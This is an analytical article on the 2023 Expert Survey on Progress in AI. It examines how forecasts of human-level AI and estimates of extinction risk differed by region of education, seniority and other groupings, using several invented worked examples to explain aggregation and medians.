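# How answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers differed by region, seniority, employer and prior thought about AI's impact

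## What was the 2023 survey, and how were its respondents grouped?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks published AI researchers when machines will be able to do all the work people do and whether that will go well for humanity. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022 and October 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered the third wave (the 2023 survey). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Respondents disagreed widely on both questions, and some of the disagreement was related to factors such as where they had studied or how much they had already thought about the subject. How far to trust those patterns depends a good deal on how AI Impacts ran the survey and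 grouped the answers.

Katja Grace, who has led every wave of the survey, mentions a fourth in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. Writing after the 2023 paper came out in a journal in October 2025, she said the fourth wave ran in 2024 and its results were "coming soon". No results seem to have appeared since.

The 2023 results were published twice under the title *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The preprint of January 2024, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), has seven authors and covers the 2023 wave. The version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) has nine authors, reports the 2022 and 2023 waves side by side, and adds a table by seniority that also appears on the survey's web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The headline figures for 2023 and the other tables by group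 are the same in both. The team wrote in the preprint that most demographic factors "showed minimal influence" on respondents' beliefs about human-level AI, but in JAIR they wrote that most had no "statistically significant association" with those beliefs. The JAIR wording is weaker but better supported, because several of these comparisons involved only about 200 people, too few to show that an influence is small.

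### Who took part

AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey with colleagues at the universities of Bonn and Oxford. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which machine-learning researchers widely regard as the top three conferences; AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics; and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). The 2022 survey went to only a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered it.

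The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. In total, 2,778 people, or 15% of those with a working address, had answered at least one question when the survey closed on October 24. The median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years.

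The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, far too short to cover everything the team wanted to ask, so the software gave each respondent a random selection of questions. For example, each respondent gave forecasts for four of 39 narrow tasks and saw one of three questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it (excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions), so a low response count doesn't mean that people refused to answer. Because questions were assigned at random, the people who saw each one are a fair sample of all respondents, though the smaller sample makes the results less precise.

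### What they had to forecast

The main forecasting question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast from 1,714 usable answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

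A separate random subset got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts are almost 70 years apart. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and the FAOL group first considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

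Each forecast question also came in two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until they thought the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last interval was 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier wave that the team kept so that the waves would match. Half the respondents were randomly assigned to each framing, and they kept the same one throughout the survey.

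Nearly all respondents answered the question about long-run impact. They were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

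The three extinction questions came later in the survey. One was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely human inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause that outcome. The third was how likely AI progress is to cause it within 100 years.

| Question | Answers | Overall result in 2023 |
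| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 1,714 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL | 774 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction, any AI cause | 1,321 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction, through loss of control | 661 | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Extinction, any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

Respondents in this table gave higher probabilities when asked about extinction from losing control of AI than when asked the broader question about extinction from AI, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. It is also unclear what outcomes respondents had in mind, since AI Impacts concedes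 that the answers do not separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction.

These forecasts show what researchers believed in October 2023, not what AI can do now. Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint that respondents put AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away, but AI has already solved problems of that kind.

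### From three answers to one curve

The team fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves to get the aggregate forecast. That forecast reaches 50% in 2047, the headline year.

The curve is a gamma distribution's cumulative function. It starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers control it: a shape *k* and a time scale *θ*. The probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

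F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve top out at 100%. With three answers and only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so the fit comes as close to them as it can.

In the simplest case, k = 1, the formula becomes F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the number of years at which the respondent reaches 50%. Suppose a respondent called Ada, in the fixed-probabilities framing, gives HLMI a 10% chance within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33. Those answers fit the curve with m = 10. Another invented respondent, Ben, in the fixed-years framing, gives it a 13% chance within 10 years, 24% within 20 and 43% within 40, which fits m = 50. The two curves can be compared even though Ada and Ben answered different questions.

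| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 43% | 68% |

The average curve crosses 50% at about year 20, well before year 30, the midpoint between Ada's 10 and Ben's 50. This is because the curve averages the forecasters' probabilities in each year, not the years themselves. A confident early forecaster adds a lot of probability in the near term, and a late one can't subtract any.

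A third respondent, Cy, thinks HLMI will never happen. The team recorded answers like "never" as 100,000,000 years, so Cy's curve stays at zero for any date of interest, and including Cy moves the 50% point of the group's average from year 20 to about year 54. Grace and colleagues correctly note that their analysis was insensitive to the exact size of that stand-in number, but the result is still sensitive to how many people say "never". A few such answers in a small group can make its average forecast much later than its typical member's.

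Before fitting the data, the team removed nonsensical or incomplete answers, such as sets of probabilities that fell as the dates got later. This excluded about 1,350 of the 17,793 answers on milestones.

Other ways of analysing the answers are also reasonable. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. His summary chart combines the questions on tasks and occupations and shows the median expert instead of the average curve. A forum post sharing his report was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. Pooling the HLMI answers with the much later FAOL answers would make the headline date later, however the answers were averaged. The code is public, as AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced, so anyone can try other choices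 on the same data.

### Medians, means and shares

Probabilities of catastrophe raise a similar problem. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 15.6% because the 60% answer makes up most of the total. Answers to the first extinction question follow the same pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median describes a typical respondent but doesn't show how worried the most worried are, and a minority with very high answers can raise the mean substantially.

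The median can also hide differences because people like round numbers. If many respondents answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there while opinion on either side of it moves. That seems to have happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both years, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Two groups of researchers with a median of 5% may therefore still differ, so it is worth looking for a mean or a share before calling them alike.

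The reported shares also depend on the exact cut-off. For the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than" 10% chance, and in another that they gave at least 10%. The difference matters because many people answered exactly 10%. "At least" is presumably right, since the figure these numbers come from uses "10% or higher".

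### Where the groups come from

The survey assigned question framings at random, so a gap between the two halves of respondents (a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other) is an effect of the wording. Researchers aren't randomly assigned to a first degree in Asia or a job in industry, so a gap between groups like these may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who ends up in each group rather than from what membership does to people.

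| Grouping | Source of the information | People in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate region | Respondents' own answers, to judge by the numbers | 1,609 for HLMI |
| Amount of thought | Respondents' own rating | Question put to everyone |
| Citations | Public data on a random sample of 369 | 229 for HLMI |
| Year of starting a PhD | Same sample | Unknown |
| Gender | Same sample | Unknown |
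| Industry or academia | Same sample, perhaps also the survey | Unknown |
| Time in field | Unclear | 208 for HLMI |
| Publication venue | The venues' author lists | 1,895 and 1,375 |

The team looked up some variables, including citations, for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded, making what they call best guesses from public information. They did this mainly to see whether the two samples differed, but they also used the data to compare respondents' opinions, which is why the comparisons by citations are so small. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast. The same share of the 369 sampled respondents would be 228 people, and the citation comparison has 229. Each quarter of that group has fewer than 65 people. A percentage estimated from 57 people has a margin of error of up to 13 points either way, compared with 4 points for the 624 respondents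 who took a first degree in Asia.

The data on undergraduate region must have come from the survey itself, because it covers 1,609 people and the looked-up sample had only 369. Region was also looked up, but descriptions of that data differ. The JAIR paper refers to "people in Asia", while the FAQ refers to people who did their undergraduate study there. It is unclear whether time in field came from the survey or the looked-up sample. Some respondents reported how long they had worked in their main area, but the HLMI comparison covers 208 people, few enough to have come from the looked-up sample, and the paper doesn't specify the source.

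For amount of thought, respondents rated how much they had considered "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The scale had five steps with examples, from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

Venue is the one grouping that the team could read straight off the invitation list, and it made little difference. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the other four venues were about a quarter of a year apart on HLMI and about six years apart on FAOL, which is small beside the FAOL forecast's 93 years. (The counts in the table include 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing.)

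The team preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can deposit a plan before they see their data. But Grace and colleagues don't identify in the JAIR paper which group comparisons were in that plan and which they added later, so it is safer to treat them all as exploratory. Testing eight groupings on five questions would make forty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would come out "significant" by chance alone. A gap that recurs in separate waves is much less likely to be due to chance. The paper reports one such gap, with researchers whose first degree was from Asia expecting HLMI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

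## Do researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner?

Researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner in all four surveys for which a comparison exists (2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023). In the 2023 survey, which had the most respondents, the combined forecast of people who took their first degree in Asia reached a 50% chance of HLMI 11 years earlier than the forecast of everyone else. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, and some of it could come from a minority of people with very late forecasts.

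### The 2023 result

In the JAIR paper, Grace and colleagues compare Asia with all other regions combined to get the 11-year figure. Their "significantly sooner" result for 2016, 2022 and 2023 compares Asia with North America only. They do not give the 2023 gap between Asia and North America in years, so the 11-year figure does not apply to it. They put the 11-year figure in the main text of the preprint, but in JAIR they moved it to an appendix on participation bias and put the claim about North America in the main text.

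The evidence for 2023 is a chart with four averaged curves: Asia (624 respondents), Europe (499), North America (414) and other regions (72). Grace and colleagues don't give a test statistic, a confidence interval or a 50% date for any region, so readers can't check whether the word "significantly" is justified.

There is no published test of the gap, but the published totals allow a rough check. The combined forecast for 2023 reaches 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, and the simple curve from the example of Ada and Ben (k = 1) passes within a percentage point of both. If the two groups' curves also have that shape, an 11-year gap means that the Asian group reaches 50% after about 18 years (2041) and everyone else after about 29 (2052). Sampling error in groups of 624 and 985 could move the gap by about three years either way, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

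### Earlier surveys

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | Reported gap | Published test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 259, before cleaning | Asia 44 years sooner than North America | Strong (p < 0.0001) |
| 2019 | 289 | Asia about 38% sooner than North America | Weak (p < 0.05 before correction) |
| 2022 | 461 | Asia sooner than North America, size not given | "Significantly", no figures |
| 2023 | 1,714 | Asia 11 years sooner than all other regions combined | "Significantly" for North America, no figures |

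The gap first appeared in the 2016 survey, which went only to researchers who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported that the averaged forecast of respondents with a first degree from Asia reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 30 years, against 74 years for North America. There was a similar gap between the two countries with the most respondents, China at 28 years and the United States at 76.

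Grace and colleagues also ran a regression on the 2016 answers to compare regions while holding gender, citations, seniority and question framing fixed. It modeled the logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's own 50% date, so differences between groups are ratios. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05, which means a respondent educated in North America typically gave a date about 2.9 (e^1.05) times as far away as a similar respondent educated in Asia (95% range 1.9 to 4.3). For respondents educated in Europe, the ratio to Asia was about 1.7.

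Respondents in 2016 also forecast the automation of four occupations and of all labor (FAOL). The paper gives the years until a 50% chance by region:

| To be automated | Asia | Europe | North America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104 | 131 | 169 |

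Respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America in every row, but the difference for truck drivers was less than half a year, and respondents educated in Europe gave the earliest date for AI researchers. The Asian forecasts also contradict each other, because the date for automating all occupations is five years before the date for automating AI researchers, which is one of those occupations. Such inconsistencies are to be expected, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, perhaps 30 of them educated in Asia. The regional gap in FAOL forecasts is much less reliable than the gap in HLMI forecasts.

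*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Two members of the team had worked on the 2016 survey, but they changed the question. They defined HLMI as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than "every task", and it drops the condition that machines must also be cheaper. They also combined the forecasts using the medians of the two numbers that describe each person's curve, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

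AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because the definition was reworded. This matters more for comparing forecast dates between surveys than for comparing two regions within the 2019 survey, where everyone in the main sample saw the same definition.

Zhang and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia had shorter timelines than those educated in North America. They report a 49% difference, but they seem to have read a log-scale coefficient as a percentage. In their model with only demographic variables, the coefficient for Asia is −0.472, and e^−0.472 is 0.62, so the forecasts were 38% shorter. In their largest model, which adds question framing and professional background, the coefficient is −0.495, so the forecasts were 39% shorter. They write that only question framing was significant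 in the largest model, but their table also marks Asia as significant.

The 2019 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 2% shorter to 60% shorter. Zhang and colleagues say that none of their significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many things at once. The 2019 result would be weak evidence on its own, but the 2016 survey had already singled out the comparison between Asia and North America, so this was not a chance finding from a general search.

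The only published evidence for 2022 is the statement in JAIR that the gap was significant. The 2022 results page has no regional breakdown, but AI Impacts released an anonymized dataset for that wave, so it may be possible to calculate the gap.

The surveys drew on overlapping populations, so some people may have answered more than once. But repeat respondents can't explain why the gap recurred in 2023, because at most 352 of that year's respondents could have taken part in 2016.

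### Has the gap shrunk?

The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are between different groups, so they don't show that the gap shrank by three quarters. The 2016 figure is the difference between Asia and North America, which had by far the latest forecast that year. The 2023 figure is the difference between Asia and everyone else, including Europeans, whose forecast fell between those of Asia and North America.

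Grace and colleagues did not publish a 2016 curve for respondents who studied outside Asia, but their other numbers limit where it could lie. The combined forecast for all respondents reached 50% after 45 years. That date must fall between the dates for the two groups, and the Asian group reached 50% after 30 years, so everyone else must have reached it after more than 45 years, a gap of more than 15 years. About a third of the 2016 respondents whose region was known had studied in Asia. Using that share and the simple curve shape again, everyone else would have reached 50% after about 56 years, which makes the gap about 26 years.

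On that estimate, the gap in years has more than halved. However, everyone's forecasts also became much shorter, with the overall 50% date going from 45 years away to 24. The date for everyone else was about 1.9 times as far off as the Asian group's in 2016 and about 1.6 times as far off in 2023. The relative gap therefore narrowed only a little, and even that could be noise in the 2016 figures.

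The 2016 figures are noisy because the groups were small. If the 259 people who answered the HLMI question had the same regional mix as respondents overall, about 80 of them had studied in Asia and 65 in North America. An average of 65 people's probabilities can be off by up to 12 points. A curve that doesn't reach 50% until year 74 rises by only about half a point a year around that date, so a 5-point error moves the 50% date by about ten years. The 2023 curves are steeper and come from several hundred people each, so their 50% dates are much more stable.

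The 44-year difference may also be too large. Differences that stand out in small first studies are more often overestimated than underestimated, because a result that chance had shrunk would have attracted less attention. On the same ratio measure, adjusted Asian forecasts were about 65% shorter than North American ones in 2016 and 38% shorter in 2019, which gives some support for this. But the margins of error on those two estimates overlap, so they are also compatible with no change.

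Surveying the same people again would show whether one group's views had moved towards the other's. Zhang and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. That is about a dozen people, far too few to show how the views of researchers educated in Asia had changed.

Because of this gap, the overall 50% date depends slightly on who takes part. Among respondents with a known region, the share educated in Asia rose from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Under the estimated 2023 curves, that increase brings the overall 50% date forward by less than a year, so it explains almost none of the shift in that date since 2016.

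### What the gap means for individual researchers

The 11-year gap is between two averaged curves. A typical researcher educated in Asia may expect HLMI 11 years sooner than a typical researcher educated elsewhere, but the curves could also be 11 years apart for other reasons. The table below shows two invented cases that use the simple curve shape and the real group sizes, and both match the published results for 2023.

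| | Case A: everyone differs | Case B: a minority differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person educated in Asia gives a 50% date of | 18 years | 19 years |
| Each person educated elsewhere gives a 50% date of | 29 years | 19 years for three quarters of them; the rest say "never" |
| Averaged curve for Asia reaches 50% after | 18 years | 19 years |
| Averaged curve for everyone else reaches 50% after | 29 years | 30 years |
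| Curve for all respondents reaches 50% after | 24 years | 24 years |

In case A, everyone educated outside Asia expects HLMI 11 years later than the Asian group does. In case B, most of them have the same view as that group, and the whole gap comes from the quarter who think HLMI will never happen. Real groups are less uniform, and probably fewer than a quarter would say "never", but very late dates would have a similar effect. Grace and colleagues don't report the median individual forecast by region for 2023, or the share of each region that answered "never". Either would help to tell the cases apart.

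The 2016 regression is better evidence about individuals because it used each respondent's own 50% date, not an average of curves. Grace and colleagues fitted it with a method that gives little weight to extreme answers, so a few people saying "never" could not have produced the ratio of 2.9 between North America and Asia. Ordinary respondents in the two regions therefore differed, at least in 2016.

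Even so, forecasts from the two regions overlapped a lot. In 2016, a randomly chosen respondent educated in North America would have given a later date than one educated in Asia about seven times in ten, judging roughly from the spread of individual answers implied by the regression's standard errors. If region made no difference, it would have been five in ten. If the relative gap has narrowed since, the figure is now closer to five. Knowing where a researcher took a first degree is therefore not much help in guessing their forecast.

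In 2023, the wording of the HLMI question made a bigger difference than region. Its two framings produced 50% dates 17 years apart, compared with 11 years between the regional groups. Framing also had the larger effect in 2019, when the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts about 43% shorter and a first degree from Asia made them 39% shorter in the same model. In 2016, region had about three times the effect of framing on the log scale. Framing can't be the cause of the regional gap, because random assignment should have given each region a similar mix of framings.

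### Has either group been more accurate?

Nobody can say yet. The papers on these surveys contain no accuracy scores by region, for HLMI or for any of the narrower milestones.

It is too early to tell which group's forecasts are more accurate. The 2016 forecasts reach a 50% chance of HLMI in 2046 for researchers educated in Asia and in 2090 for those educated in North America. The combined 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, but this is very weak evidence against the researchers who gave the highest near-term probabilities, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

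Narrower milestones are more useful for checking forecasts because some have been reached. Zhang and colleagues checked how many had been met by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four would be, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both of the milestones reached from the 2016 list came earlier than respondents had expected. Respondents had put a 50% chance on AI winning at poker by mid-2021, and researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon announced a system that beat top players in July 2019. Respondents had also put a 50% chance on AI beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind published a system that passed the human benchmark in March 2020.

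Zhang and colleagues planned to score individual researchers as more milestones were met, and to check whether those with accurate milestone forecasts also had distinctive views on HLMI. Scoring accuracy by region would have been impractical with the early surveys, because some milestones in 2016 had as few as 24 forecasts. The 2023 survey has around 250 per task, of which about 100 would come from respondents educated in Asia, enough for a meaningful comparison.

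Even if one region's researchers forecast the milestones more accurately, that would not show that their HLMI forecasts were more reliable. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how soon a person expected HLMI and how soon they expected the milestones (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). Similarly, the 2016 forecasts from Asia and North America were 44 years apart for HLMI but almost the same for truck driving.

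This also weakens the argument that AI's recent progress has already proved the Asian group right. AI has progressed faster than many of these forecasts, especially in mathematics. Respondents put AI that could routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals 43 years away in 2016 and 22 years away in 2023, but AI has already proved theorems of that standard. This supports the individuals who gave early dates for mathematics, but they may not be the same people who gave early dates for HLMI, and the published results don't show where they studied.

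## Do researchers from different regions see different risks?

In the 2023 survey, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years sooner than everyone else and were somewhat more optimistic about its effects on humanity. That optimism is compatible with their higher median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, which was 10%, compared with 5% for researchers educated in North America or Europe. A difference of about five respondents in every hundred would be enough to double the median, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks.

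### What each region answered

Grace and colleagues give the median probability of each outcome in the long-run impact question, which assumes that HLMI will exist, by the region where respondents were undergraduates. They report the medians for the extinction questions separately.

| Outcome | Asia | North America | Other locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
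| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar (separate question) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

The first five rows add up to less than 100% because the median in each row can come from a different person. For the same reason, the Asian medians of 15% and 30% don't mean that the typical respondent gave a 45% chance of a good outcome.

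Zhang and colleagues measured optimism in the 2019 survey by giving each outcome a value from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and weighting the values by probability. Respondents that year scored 0.59, about midway between "neutral" and "on balance good". The same method, applied to the 2023 medians rescaled to add up to 100%, gives about 0.5 for Asia, 0.3 for North America and 0.2 for other locations. Using rescaled medians is crude (it gives 0.7 for 2019 instead of 0.59), but it suggests that the regions were about a quarter of a step apart on this scale.

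The differences between Asia and North America in these three rows depend on one another, because each respondent had 100% to divide and could give more to good outcomes only by giving less to something else. Grace and colleagues publish no group sizes or significance test for these medians. If the regional mix was the same as for the HLMI forecasts, about 1,000 of the answers came from people educated in Asia and about 650 from people educated in North America.

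### Can optimists give a higher chance of extinction?

In the whole sample, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Someone who expects AI to change the world completely may give higher chances to both very good and very bad outcomes.

The Asian group's median was 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" but 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, a difference that is harder to explain. Nearly everyone answered both the impact question and one of the extinction questions, so the two medians come mostly from the same people.

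Assuming that HLMI will exist should raise estimates of extinction risk, so the assumption can't explain this. A respondent who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, should give an estimate of 8% without the assumption, unless they also see a danger from AI that falls short of HLMI.

The format of the questions probably matters more. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes in the impact question, but gave a single probability for each extinction question. Respondents as a whole gave higher probabilities to the extinction questions, with means of 14% to 19%, than to the "extremely bad" outcome, which had a mean of 9%.

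The extinction questions also cover more outcomes because they include disempowerment. A respondent might count people living comfortably in a world run by machines as disempowerment without calling it extremely bad. This could make the two answers consistent, but nobody knows how many respondents thought this way.

### How a few people can double a median

Respondents seem to have favored round numbers. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points for the question on extinction from any AI cause and 29 points for the one on loss of control, which would fit ranges of 1% to 20% and 1% to 30%. The 17.5% median in the regional table also fits this pattern, since the two middle answers in that group were probably 15% and 20%. If so, one more answer of 15% or less would have made the median 15%.

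When answers cluster like this, the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. The table below shows 100 invented respondents before and after three of them raise their answers.

| Probability of extinction | Original answers | Three people move from 5% to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30 people | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 23 |
| 20% | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| **Median** | 5% | 10% |
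| **Mean** | 12.0% | 12.2% |

Three people raising their estimates slightly doubles the median but barely changes the mean.

Something similar happened between real surveys. The median for "extremely bad" was 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only from 7% to 9%. (The two surveys defined HLMI differently, so even the change in the mean may not reflect a change of opinion.)

### How large is the regional gap?

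About 47% of answers to the extinction questions were 10% or higher. If another four in every hundred had been that high, the overall median would have been 10% instead of 5%.

From that we can work out the smallest regional gap that fits the published medians. A median of 10% means that at least half of the Asian group answered 10% or more. If exactly half did, and 39% of respondents had studied in Asia, then about 45% of everyone else must have answered 10% or more. So the medians fit a gap as small as 50% to 45%, but they don't show whether the real gap is larger.

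This calculation pools the answers to all three extinction questions, which is the most natural reading of a single figure for each region. Grace and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the answers or used only one question. The choice could change the figures, since the median for the whole sample ranged from 5% to 10% depending on the wording. But respondents were assigned a question at random, so pooling is very unlikely to have created a regional gap by itself. The choice mainly affects how many people are compared.

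| If the regional medians used | Answers | Share giving at least 10% | Smallest gap that fits | Margin of error on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three questions | 2,637 | 47% | 5 points | ±4 |
| Any AI cause | 1,321 | 47% | 5 points | ±6 |
| Loss of control | 661 | 51% | 4 points | ±8 |
| Any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 14 points | ±8 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume the same regional mix as for the HLMI forecasts. If Grace and colleagues used only the question on any AI cause or only the one on loss of control, the smallest gap could be due to chance. If they pooled all three questions, even the smallest gap would be slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

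A modest difference between regions could also explain why the medians for "extremely bad" were the same. Suppose 42% of the Asian group and 35% of everyone else gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that 51% of the Asian group and 44% of everyone else gave at least 10% when asked about extinction separately. These invented shares match the published totals and could produce the published medians. The Asian group would be slightly more worried on both questions, but its median would be higher only for extinction, where its share passes 50%. Other combinations also fit, including some in which the regions differ only on the extinction questions.

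Regional means would help decide between these possibilities. Answers to the question on any AI cause had a standard deviation of 23 points, so with about 480 people in the Asian group and 760 elsewhere, a gap of three points between the means would be unlikely to arise by chance. The share of respondents above several cut-offs in each region would show whether the regions differ in their typical members or in a very worried minority. In the whole sample, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and they could be spread evenly or concentrated in one region. Confidence intervals for the medians would probably run from 5% to 10% in some groups, which would be a reason not to make too much of the difference. The anonymized answers are public, so if they include region, anyone could calculate these figures.

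There is stronger evidence that researchers in every region took the risk seriously than that the regions differed. In every region, the median estimate was at least 5% for both an "extremely bad" outcome and extinction. This finding is also less sensitive to a few answers than the regional differences are. In the whole sample, 58% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad", so the median would stay at 5% even if several people in every hundred lowered their estimates.

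### What the 2019 survey found about AI safety

The 2019 survey asked about AI safety and other risks without asking for probabilities. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report average ratings by the region where respondents earned their first degree, with separate figures for China and the United States.

| Average rating in 2019 | Asia | Europe | North America | China | United States |
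| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0–4) | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.98 | 2.48 |
| Importance of safe, trustworthy AI aligned with human values (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Importance of preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties (0–3) | 2.39 | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition over AI (0–3) | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 1.90 |

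The survey described AI safety research broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Respondents educated in North America were the most familiar with it, but their lead over the Asian group is small enough to be chance. The half-point gap between the United States and China is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. The 42 people educated in China account for much of the low Asian average, since the other 56 people in the group averaged about 2.3.

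Lower familiarity was not clearly associated with lower support. Overall, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues compared support by place of first degree, controlling for familiarity, gender, workplace and place of work. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), respondents educated in the United States scored 0.09 higher than those educated in Asia, and those educated in Europe scored 0.13 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 284 people, the analysis could have missed a real difference of nearly half a point.

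The Asian group rated safe and aligned AI as more important than the North American group did, by about 2.3 standard errors. This fits with the Asian group's higher extinction estimates in 2023, but it is weak support for them. The survey covered 13 issues, and each respondent rated only five, so a few gaps of this size would probably appear by chance.

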